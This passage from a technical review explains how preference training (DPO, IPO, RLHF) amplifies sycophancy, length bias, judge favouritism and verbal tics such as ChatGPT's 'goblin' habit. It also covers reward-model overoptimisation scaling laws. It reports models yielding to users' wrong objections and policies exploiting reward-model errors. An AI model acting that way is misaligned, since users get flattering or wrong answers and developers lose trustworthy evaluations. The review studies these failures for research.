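| Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

In the first row, the trained model is nearly three times as sycophantic as the teacher it was supposed to imitate. This makes sense if DPO learns the difference between the teachers. The best-fitting score for such pairs is ln(p_C/p_R), so the ideal policy multiplies its starting probabilities by a power of p_C/p_R. A habit that is uncommon in one teacher but very rare in the other can then become common in the trained model. The log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation across the trained models.

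The ratio doesn't explain every result. The two Llama teachers in the fourth row were about equally sycophantic, yet the trained model's rate rose by 9 points. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from imitating a larger model in other ways. The OLMo-2 teachers help test this because the smaller one was more sycophantic. Choosing the larger one's answers didn't raise the rate, but this is only one pair of models.

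Swapping the labels, as in the last row, doesn't give a usable model. It trains the model to imitate the much weaker teacher. Accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many answers ran past the length limit.

Training on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones made a large difference. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other contrastive objectives, which raise the probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones, gave rates between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is doubtful because nearly half of that model's replies contained no readable answer, but two of the other objectives also exceeded 40%.

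Blank and colleagues tested whether a few bad pairs were responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two answers matched that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same technique had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

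The filtering seems to have failed because the signal is spread thinly over the whole set, so any large sample contains enough of it. Training on 10,000 random strong-versus-weak pairs gave a rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27%, and 75,000 gave 31%.

Changing which models write the answers does affect sycophancy. Tülu 3, another open model, was trained with DPO on pairs of answers that GPT had judged from a mixed pool, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend using teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice means letting a judge choose from a large pool of answers.

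All the trained models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The increase depended on how the user objected. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave way 97.5% of the time even before DPO, so DPO could barely raise that rate.

### Judges related to the data

When a model judges a pool of answers, it may favour text that resembles its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from every model family tested favoured answers from their own family, even though none judged its own output. On average, the judges assigned tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability of tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the favouritism by 61%, so much of it may be a preference for familiar wording.

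The preference can also extend to models from other families. If GPT-4o writes the training answers for a Mistral model, that model picks up some of GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o may then overrate the model when judging it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the problem and defines it as an inflated score caused by a relationship between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

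To measure this leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers by SFT, then had all three models judge the trained copies against one another. The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same copy. Suppose GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its answers a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that copy 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The score is the average of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini and its own copy.

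The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Copies of a Qwen model gave a similar pattern. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case we wouldn't expect either to favour its own copy over the other's. We can't tell from the score alone which of two disagreeing judges is wrong. But on a separate set of comparisons with human labels, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on GPT output.

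The bias was nearly as strong when the generator had been trained on the judge's answers, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the experiment. It was much smaller when the judge and generator only belonged to the same family, at 8.9% for judges from the same series and 2.8% for more distant relatives. The score was also lower, at 5.2%, when the copies were trained with DPO instead of SFT. Li and colleagues attribute the lower DPO score to pairwise training, but in that experiment the related model seems to have supplied only the labels. A model's own text may simply transmit more of its style than its verdicts do.

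The judges could rarely tell which answers came from models trained on their own output. A small classifier trained to pick the source from three options was right 82% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable traces. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting targeted style and to 9.8% when it targeted formatting. Those features may not explain the drop, because rewriting also puts both sides' answers into the rewriting model's own style.

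Favouritism doesn't always change the outcome of an evaluation. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family, but accounting for this changed the models' ranking little. To avoid favouritism, *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test, but this rule would still let a GPT judge score a Mistral model trained on GPT's answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) checks for favouritism in this kind of case by comparing Claude's scores for models trained on Claude-written data with a control judge's scores.

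## Why the training objective gives weight to artefacts

Raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model trained on those choices gave scores that closely followed length. To explain how a weak tendency in the labels can have such a strong effect on scores, Moya and colleagues simplify preference training until they can solve for the weight it gives each feature. The solution also shows when an artefact should get no weight.

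### DPO as logistic regression

Suppose each answer has a list of numerical features, φ. Some measure quality, such as whether the temperature for La Paz is right, and others measure artefacts, such as length. Moya and colleagues assume that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of these features, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Training changes the weights, and θ is the change from the starting model's weights.

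For each preference pair, let Δφ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. DPO compares how far the two answers' log-probabilities have moved, and in this simplified model the difference is the weighted sum θ·Δφ. The DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β θ·Δφ)

This is logistic regression on the feature differences. A reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features has the same loss with β = 1, so the argument also applies to the reward models in RLHF.

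Each pair pushes θ in the direction of Δφ with strength β(1 − σ(z)), where z = βθ·Δφ is the predicted gap between the answers. At the start θ is zero, so every pair pushes with strength β/2. The push weakens as the model becomes surer of the label. While z is small, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, and the average push over all pairs is

(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ

Here μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is a matrix that holds the average product of each pair of feature differences. Training settles where the push is zero:

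Σθ = (2/β) μ

The labels affect only μ. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a pair reverses the sign of every difference between the two answers but leaves the products of those differences unchanged, so Σ depends only on which answers the raters compared.

The approximation is accurate to within 0.02 for gaps of up to 1. At a gap of 1, the model gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning. At a gap of 2, the error reaches 0.12.

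### An example with two features

Suppose every pair contains one better answer and one longer answer, which may or may not be the same one. The difference in quality is +1 if the raters chose the better answer and −1 if they didn't, and the difference in length works the same way. The raters choose the better answer 55% of the time, so its average, μ_c, is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The better answer is also the longer one in 75% of pairs, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.5. Solving the equation for the two weights, and multiplying by β so that they can go straight into σ, gives

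length weight = 2(μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

quality weight = 2(μ_c − ρμ_s) / (1 − ρ²)

where μ_s is the average difference in length. Moya and colleagues call the part of the length weight that comes from μ_s the mean bias, since it reflects how much longer the chosen answers are on average. They call the part that comes from ρμ_c correlation leakage. The table shows both parts for three groups of raters who choose the longer answer at different rates.

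| Longer answer wins | Mean bias | Leakage | Length weight | Quality weight | Better answer wins when longer | Better answer wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (μ_s = 0.05) | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.20 | 55% | 55% |
| 54% (μ_s = 0.08) | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 56% | 52% |
| 50% (μ_s = 0) | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 53% | 60% |

If raters ignore length, longer answers still win slightly more than half the time because they are usually better. The expected rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45%, or 52.5%. If longer answers win at exactly that rate, the training objective gives length no weight.

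When longer answers win 54% of the time, that is 1.5 points more than quality can explain, and length gets half as much weight as quality. When they win only 50% of the time, length gets a negative weight, because the longer answers are mostly better and raters who were neutral about length would have chosen them more often. In this formula, a positive correlation with quality lowers the weight on length, although the word "leakage" may suggest that it raises it.

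In each row, the length weight accurately reflects the raters' preference about length. It is zero if the better answer wins equally often whether it is longer or shorter. Otherwise, it is positive if the raters lean towards longer answers and negative if they lean towards shorter ones. We therefore can't tell from the 55.7% figure for WebGPT alone whether those raters valued length for its own sake. We would also need to know how often the longer answer was the better one.

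### When raters judge only by quality

Moya and colleagues' main theorem states that if either the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero, the best fit "generically" gives weight to the artefact. "Generically" means that any exceptions take up no volume among all the possible cases, just as a line takes up no area on a page. In the proof, they set aside exact cancellation, which occurs in the 52.5% row, as one of these exceptions.

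But exact cancellation is expected when raters care only about quality. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score that is a weighted sum of the quality features. Let w be the list of their true weights, with zero for every artefact. When the gaps are small, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers is μ = ½Σw. Substituting this into Σθ = (2/β)μ gives θ = w/β, so every artefact has a weight of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with quality.

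This conclusion doesn't depend on the small-gap approximation. With unlimited data, logistic regression recovers the true weights whenever its model of the labels is correct and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Exact cancellation may be rare if μ and Σ can take any values, but it always occurs when raters judge by quality alone.

The paper describes the failure as possible "even without objective misspecification". The theorem doesn't support reading this to mean that a model would learn artefacts even if it represented quality perfectly and had unlimited labels that depended only on quality. Something else has to produce an excess like the 1.5 points above.

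The simplest source is raters who reward the artefact itself. Moya and colleagues' formal assumption excludes such raters, but their own example of annotators who favour longer answers meets the theorem's actual requirement. Labels can also be assigned without judging quality. If a developer marks every answer from the stronger model as chosen, answers containing that model's characteristic phrases are chosen far more often than the phrases' connection with quality would predict.

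An excess can also arise with raters who ignore length entirely, if the model is imperfect at recognising quality. Take the raters in the 52.5% row, and suppose that the model's quality feature picks out the truly better answer in only some of the pairs, with mistakes unrelated to length. The same formula gives these weights:

| Model recognises the better answer | Weight on perceived quality | Weight on length |
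|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.10 |

Length gains weight because it correlates with the part of answer quality that the model fails to detect. A model that uses length will predict more of these raters' labels correctly, but length still becomes a shortcut once longer answers stop being better. The same probably happens in real training, because a language model can easily detect an answer's length but may not have learned facts such as the boiling point of water in La Paz.

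Raters may also care a lot about serious errors and hardly at all about small ones. A plain weighted sum then won't capture quality properly, and length may account for some of what it misses.

Finally, training may stop before the weights settle. Moya and colleagues point out that the first step moves θ in the direction of μ, so any feature that is more common in chosen answers gains weight immediately, whatever makes it more common. With the quality-only raters, length at first gains weight half as fast as quality. If training continues in very small steps, the length weight peaks at about 0.04, when the quality weight is 0.12, then returns to zero as the quality weight approaches 0.20. A single pass through the data helps prevent memorisation, but it might end while some of this temporary length weight remains.

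### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

More data reduces accidental weight. In the two-feature example with quality-only raters, fitting 10,000 pairs gives a length weight with a standard error of about 0.023, so chance could easily produce a weight of 0.02 in either direction. A million pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.0023. If the correlation between length and quality were 0.99 instead of 0.5, the standard error with 10,000 pairs would be about 0.14, nearly as large as the quality weight.

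If raters reward length, however, a larger sample only makes the estimate of their preference more precise. The fitted weight approaches 0.08, not zero. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in a new setting into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights with limited data. Their bound on this part is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so four times the data roughly halves the bound. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new setting, and this gap doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

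That second part does no harm as long as length keeps its old relationship with the right answer, so the model's reliance on length may go unnoticed. Suppose the model with a length weight of 0.08 moves to a setting where raters judge quality by the same standard but the longer answer is right only 46% of the time. Its average predicted gap in favour of the right answer falls from 0.022 to 0.010.

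Collecting pairs from a different source can help, because it changes μ and Σ. In the table of imperfect models, a model that recognised quality more reliably would also give less weight to length. A larger dataset does not guarantee either improvement.

### The experiments

Moya and colleagues began with artificial data that matched their assumptions, with five quality features and five artefacts. The learned artefact weights agreed with the formula when the predicted gaps were small. When the gaps were larger, the formula needed second-order terms to agree. As the number of pairs grew, the shortfall in the new setting levelled off above zero. The labels came from a Bradley–Terry rule. If that rule had used quality alone, and nothing else had linked the artefacts to the labels, the artefact weights would have been zero. The experiment therefore confirms the formula for data with an excess,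 but it doesn't show that ordinary preference data has one.

The experimenters then scrambled the features with a random nonlinear function, so that no single input to the model measured either quality or an artefact, and trained a small neural network with the DPO loss. The network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the artefacts favoured the better answer than on pairs where they favoured the worse one. When the experimenters reversed the correlation, accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels, a correction called tie training, raised accuracy to about 70%.

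A plateau over a 64-fold increase in data makes small samples an unlikely explanation. The network could still have relied on artefacts because the labels contained an excess, because it couldn't fully recover quality from the scrambled inputs, or because training stopped too soon.

In the hotel experiment, spurious attributes such as lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value during training. A perfect fit would still have ignored them, yet DPO's accuracy fell sharply when the correlation reversed. The linearised equations imply that, when two features are this closely correlated, a model learns what they have in common about 200 times as fast as it learns how they differ. The model also had only about a billion parameters and may have been poor at combining price, distance and rating into an overall judgement. Either the slow learning or the limited ability could have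 left weight on lobby size even though the labels were right.

Two experiments could tell these explanations apart. Training for longer on the same amount of data would test whether the artefact weight is temporary, and giving the model the correct overall value of each hotel would test whether poor recognition of quality causes it. If the artefact weight remained after both changes, the labels would be the most likely cause.

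### Artefacts planted in training data

The theory concerns one objective at a time, so a developer can't use it to judge whether DPO is more vulnerable than other kinds of training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with SFT and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They planted artefacts in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for nine tasks, then tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on a wider range of examples.

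Some of the artefacts were cues, such as an irrelevant date, that appeared in every affected correct answer and in none of the incorrect ones. Others narrowed the range of examples. In maths problems, for instance, the team restricted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5. One problem asks how many baseball cards a girl has left (20) and then tells the model to divide that number by 20. The chosen answer divides to get 1, and the rejected answer stops just before the division.

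The table shows the average percentage accuracy of the three models when 10% and when 90% of the training examples contain artefacts. It leaves out two instruction-following tasks on which most scores were close to zero.

| Task and artefact | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers limited to 1–5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Maths, particular words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
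| Questions on a passage, particular words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
| Questions on a passage, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Questions on a passage, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Questions on a passage, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

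Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods hold up better in maths and SFT holds up better on questions about a passage. The overall scores fit that conclusion, but the changes in score from 10% to 90% contamination show a different pattern. On the passage questions, DPO scored about 30% at both levels, so its low accuracy probably has little to do with the amount of contamination. SFT started higher but had by far the largest drops. DPO's average never dropped by more than about 3 points on any task.

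The experiment does not establish that DPO is robust. DPO made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at nearly seven times the learning rate, so DPO may have learned less of everything, including the artefacts. The experiment also had no condition without artefacts, so comparing the 10% and 90% conditions would not reveal any damage that already occurs at 10%.

The tests measured accuracy rather than use of the artefact. The planted words in the maths problems included "the" and "in", which a model could learn to favour without getting any sums wrong. Restricting the answers to "no answer" did reduce accuracy sharply, because a model that follows that pattern fails the question. Even there, the effect of model size was inconsistent. With SFT, the largest model had the lowest final score, 7%, while with KTO the 8-billion-parameter model fell furthest, from 30% to 7%.

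### When one answer always wins

The formula for artefact weights relies on the predicted gaps being small, and they may not stay small for long when the chosen answer is easy to identify, as it was in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs. Pairs that the model already predicts confidently have little effect on training, so if an artefact alone predicts most of the labels, the model may then learn little about quality.

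Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that in the extreme case, where one answer in a pair always wins, the penalty for moving away from the starting model no longer restrains DPO. They traced this to the objective that DPO and RLHF share. If p is the chance that people prefer the policy's answer to a comparison answer, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods are equivalent to maximising the average of log(p / (1 − p)) minus the penalty.

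This function rises without limit as p approaches 1. Increasing p from 50% to 60% adds about 0.41, and so does increasing it from 99% to 99.33%. When p equals 1 the function is infinite, so no finite penalty can outweigh it.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces log(p / (1 − p)) with p itself, which can't exceed 1. The loss for one pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the change, since training began, in the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen answer's probability and the rejected answer's. With β at 0.1 the target for h is 5, so the ratio should grow by a factor of about 148. Growing it further makes the loss worse.

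The difference is clearest when many people have labelled a pair and its answers appear in no other pair. The table shows the value of h that minimises each loss when β is 0.1.

| Share of labels favouring answer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The last row covers every pair that has only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the gap in DPO. But the loss still has no sensible stopping point, so the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

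The same argument applies to features. If a stylistic habit of the stronger model identifies the chosen answer in every pair, increasing the weight on that habit always lowers the DPO loss, so the best weight is infinite. IPO keeps the weight finite, but it doesn't make the model rely less on style relative to quality. In Moya and colleagues' simplified model, minimising the IPO loss gives Σθ = μ/(2β), which differs from the DPO solution only by a factor of four. So for the raters who chose the longer answer 54% of the time, length would still get half as much weight as quality.

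Later papers mostly accept the diagnosis. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the concern that DPO may be under-regularised without a separately trained reward model, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's overoptimisation to an unbounded implicit reward that can dominate the penalty. Neither point shows how often this happens in language models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran their own experiments on simple problems with a few possible actions, where they could compare the learned policy directly with the starting one.

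*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO is a limited remedy because, like DPO, it controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves. If both answers in a pair became a thousand times less likely, the IPO loss would not change, even though the lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody had compared.

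A fixed target can also be too small to correct a wrong ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly if the starting model favoured the rejected answer strongly enough. Suppose the starting model was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. With β at 0.1, the target shifts that ratio by a factor of 148, which leaves the rejected answer nearly seven times as likely. Lowering β would raise the target and correct the ranking, but it would also weaken the restraint on every other pair.

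The choice of answers to compare still matters under IPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the optimal policy as an explicit function of people's preferences, the starting policy and the distribution the compared answers were sampled from. A developer can therefore get a different policy by changing the source of the answers while keeping the same raters and loss.

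## How further training amplifies and spreads an artefact

Suppose that one in a hundred of a starting model's answers opens with "Great question!", and that a reward model scores those answers 0.3 higher than the same answers without it. This is a small error on any one pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the version with the opening has a 57% chance of winning when it should have 50%. The error matters much more once a developer trains a policy against the score. The best policy under the RLHF objective weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of the opening grow by a factor of e^(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, the factor is about 20 and the phrase appears in 17% of answers. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 400 and the phrase appears in 80%.

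This is selection pressure, and its strength depends on both β and the size of the scores. Doubling every score changes no rankings but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, which in this example raises the share of answers containing the phrase from 17% to 80%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

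### Measuring overoptimisation with a "gold" model

To see when selection pressure starts to do harm, researchers have to measure true quality at many stages of training, which would take a great many human labels. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a team at OpenAI replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's scores and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

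The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected answers differ from its ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward follows

R = d(a − bd)

where R is zero for the starting model. The coefficient a is the initial gain per unit of d, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. The table gives the number of answers that each distance requires.

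| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The team chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also held at n = 60,000. In the example, choosing from 60,000 answers loses only a little of the gain, and no one would sample 200 billion in practice.

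Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n can. The team found that the true reward under reinforcement learning follows R = d(a − b ln d), where d is the distance moved and the coefficients differ from those for best-of-n. After peaking, the reward falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so a given KL value doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

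The team attributes the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was fitted on. In other InstructGPT experiments, for example, optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Random errors in the reward model don't explain the fall. If the learned score were the true score plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly select for noise, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the learned one but would keep rising.

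Developers can delay the fall by labelling the policy's latest answers and refitting the reward model. The team extended the formula for reinforcement learning and calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds instead of one adds b·d·ln k to the true reward, assuming the coefficients stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

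The experiment covers only part of the problem because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If those scores favoured confident answers, a small reward model that learned to do the same would count as accurate. The curves therefore measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels, not whether the labels match what people want.

### The same pattern in DPO

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. This happened with all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), although IPO was less prone to it. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately.

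When β allowed a large divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't have caused the decline. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

The researchers also measured how much of the implicit reward could be explained by length alone. Length explained more in smaller models and in policies that had stayed close to the starting model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. If that is right, a strong KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but may make length account for more of that movement.

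Like IPO, DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody has compared. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no rater sees C, so the labels contain no information about C's quality. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises the DPO loss, whether it splits its answers evenly between A and B or almost always writes C.

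### What newer experiments add

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats OpenAI's best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examines how the peak in true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model. In theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows only as fast as √(log M). The measured peaks fitted this closely between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √(log M) increases by only 40%. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can allow should grow in proportion to log M, so this 500-fold increase in data roughly doubles it. But log M fitted the peaks almost as well for the smallest reward model, and the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

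In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for a prompt, an AI judge picks one, and DPO updates the policy before it writes more. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the training data for smaller judges. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

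The results include clear cases of overoptimisation. One 4-billion-parameter policy was trained by a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached by a policy whose judge was the same model without any judge training.

More accurate judges often produced worse policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. When a different large judge compared stories from the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons, so its advantage is also uncertain.

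In these experiments, lowering the penalty strength β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100, so the stronger penalty was apparently preventing useful learning. This is consistent with the earlier curves, in which too little optimisation also gives poor results. Developers therefore can't choose a safe β without measuring quality.

In DPO, β doesn't control the divergence in a simple way either. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports that, under plain gradient descent, the final divergence was largest with β between 0.0025 and 0.003 and smaller on either side. This is probably because β also scales each update, so a policy trained with a very low β barely changes.

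A policy can earn a high gold rating even when its writing is oddly repetitive. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. The gold model compared stories for one prompt at a time, so it couldn't penalise an opening for recurring across prompts.

### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

A verbal habit also spread through several versions of ChatGPT. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming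 at the time.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most came from an optional personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions described an enthusiastic mentor and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. But mentions had also been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

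During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The company audited its rewards and found that this one tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions as in answers with them. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

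The habit could also spread through SFT data, because developers often include a model's own outputs in it and later models learn to imitate them. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often. Once a habit is in the SFT data, it can persist after developers remove the reward that encouraged it.

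OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reported that users noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it.

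It isn't clear whether another habit will replace the goblins after these fixes. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the model became overconfident instead.

### The reward audit

The audit starts with a suspected feature, in this case two words. Developers collect the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and group them by task. Within each task, they compare each training reward's scores for answers with and without the feature. They repeat the comparison across datasets and look for a reward that consistently favours the feature. OpenAI used Codex to help with these comparisons.

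Comparing answers to the same task prevents differences between tasks from being mistaken for an effect of the artefact. For example, requests for fantasy stories might produce both more mentions of goblins and higher scores than requests for tax advice. If developers pooled all the answers, mentioning goblins would appear to raise the score even if the reward didn't depend on it.

But even among answers to the same task, those with goblins may also have more jokes and livelier metaphors, which a reward for playful style was meant to favour. The audit therefore doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores. To test that, developers could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the answer again. The distinction matters less for predicting what training will do, because if playful answers score higher and often contain goblins, training will produce more goblins whether or not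 the word itself raises the score.

OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it examined or how much higher the goblin answers scored. The 76.2% figure therefore measures how often the reward favoured these words, not how strongly. A small difference could be enough for further training to amplify their use, as the "Great question!" example shows.

The cause is also less certain than it may seem. OpenAI is describing its own product, and outsiders can't examine the rewards or the training data. It doesn't describe a training run in which it removed only the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from that reward and how much from reusing outputs. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

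No standard evaluation had detected the goblin habit, which OpenAI contrasts with faults that lower an evaluation score or cause a spike in a training metric. Users and employees noticed it, much as users noticed the flattery in a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in 2025. The audit helped to find the cause, but only after someone had named the words to check. A method such as Movva and colleagues', which looks for features without a predefined list, might help to find those words.

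The frequent use of "rather than" is another habit that a reward model's preference isn't enough to explain. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrase was about seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and more frequent still in papers that recent GPT models wrote for the study. Raters in open preference datasets favoured the phrase, and so did open reward models, so preference training is a plausible cause.

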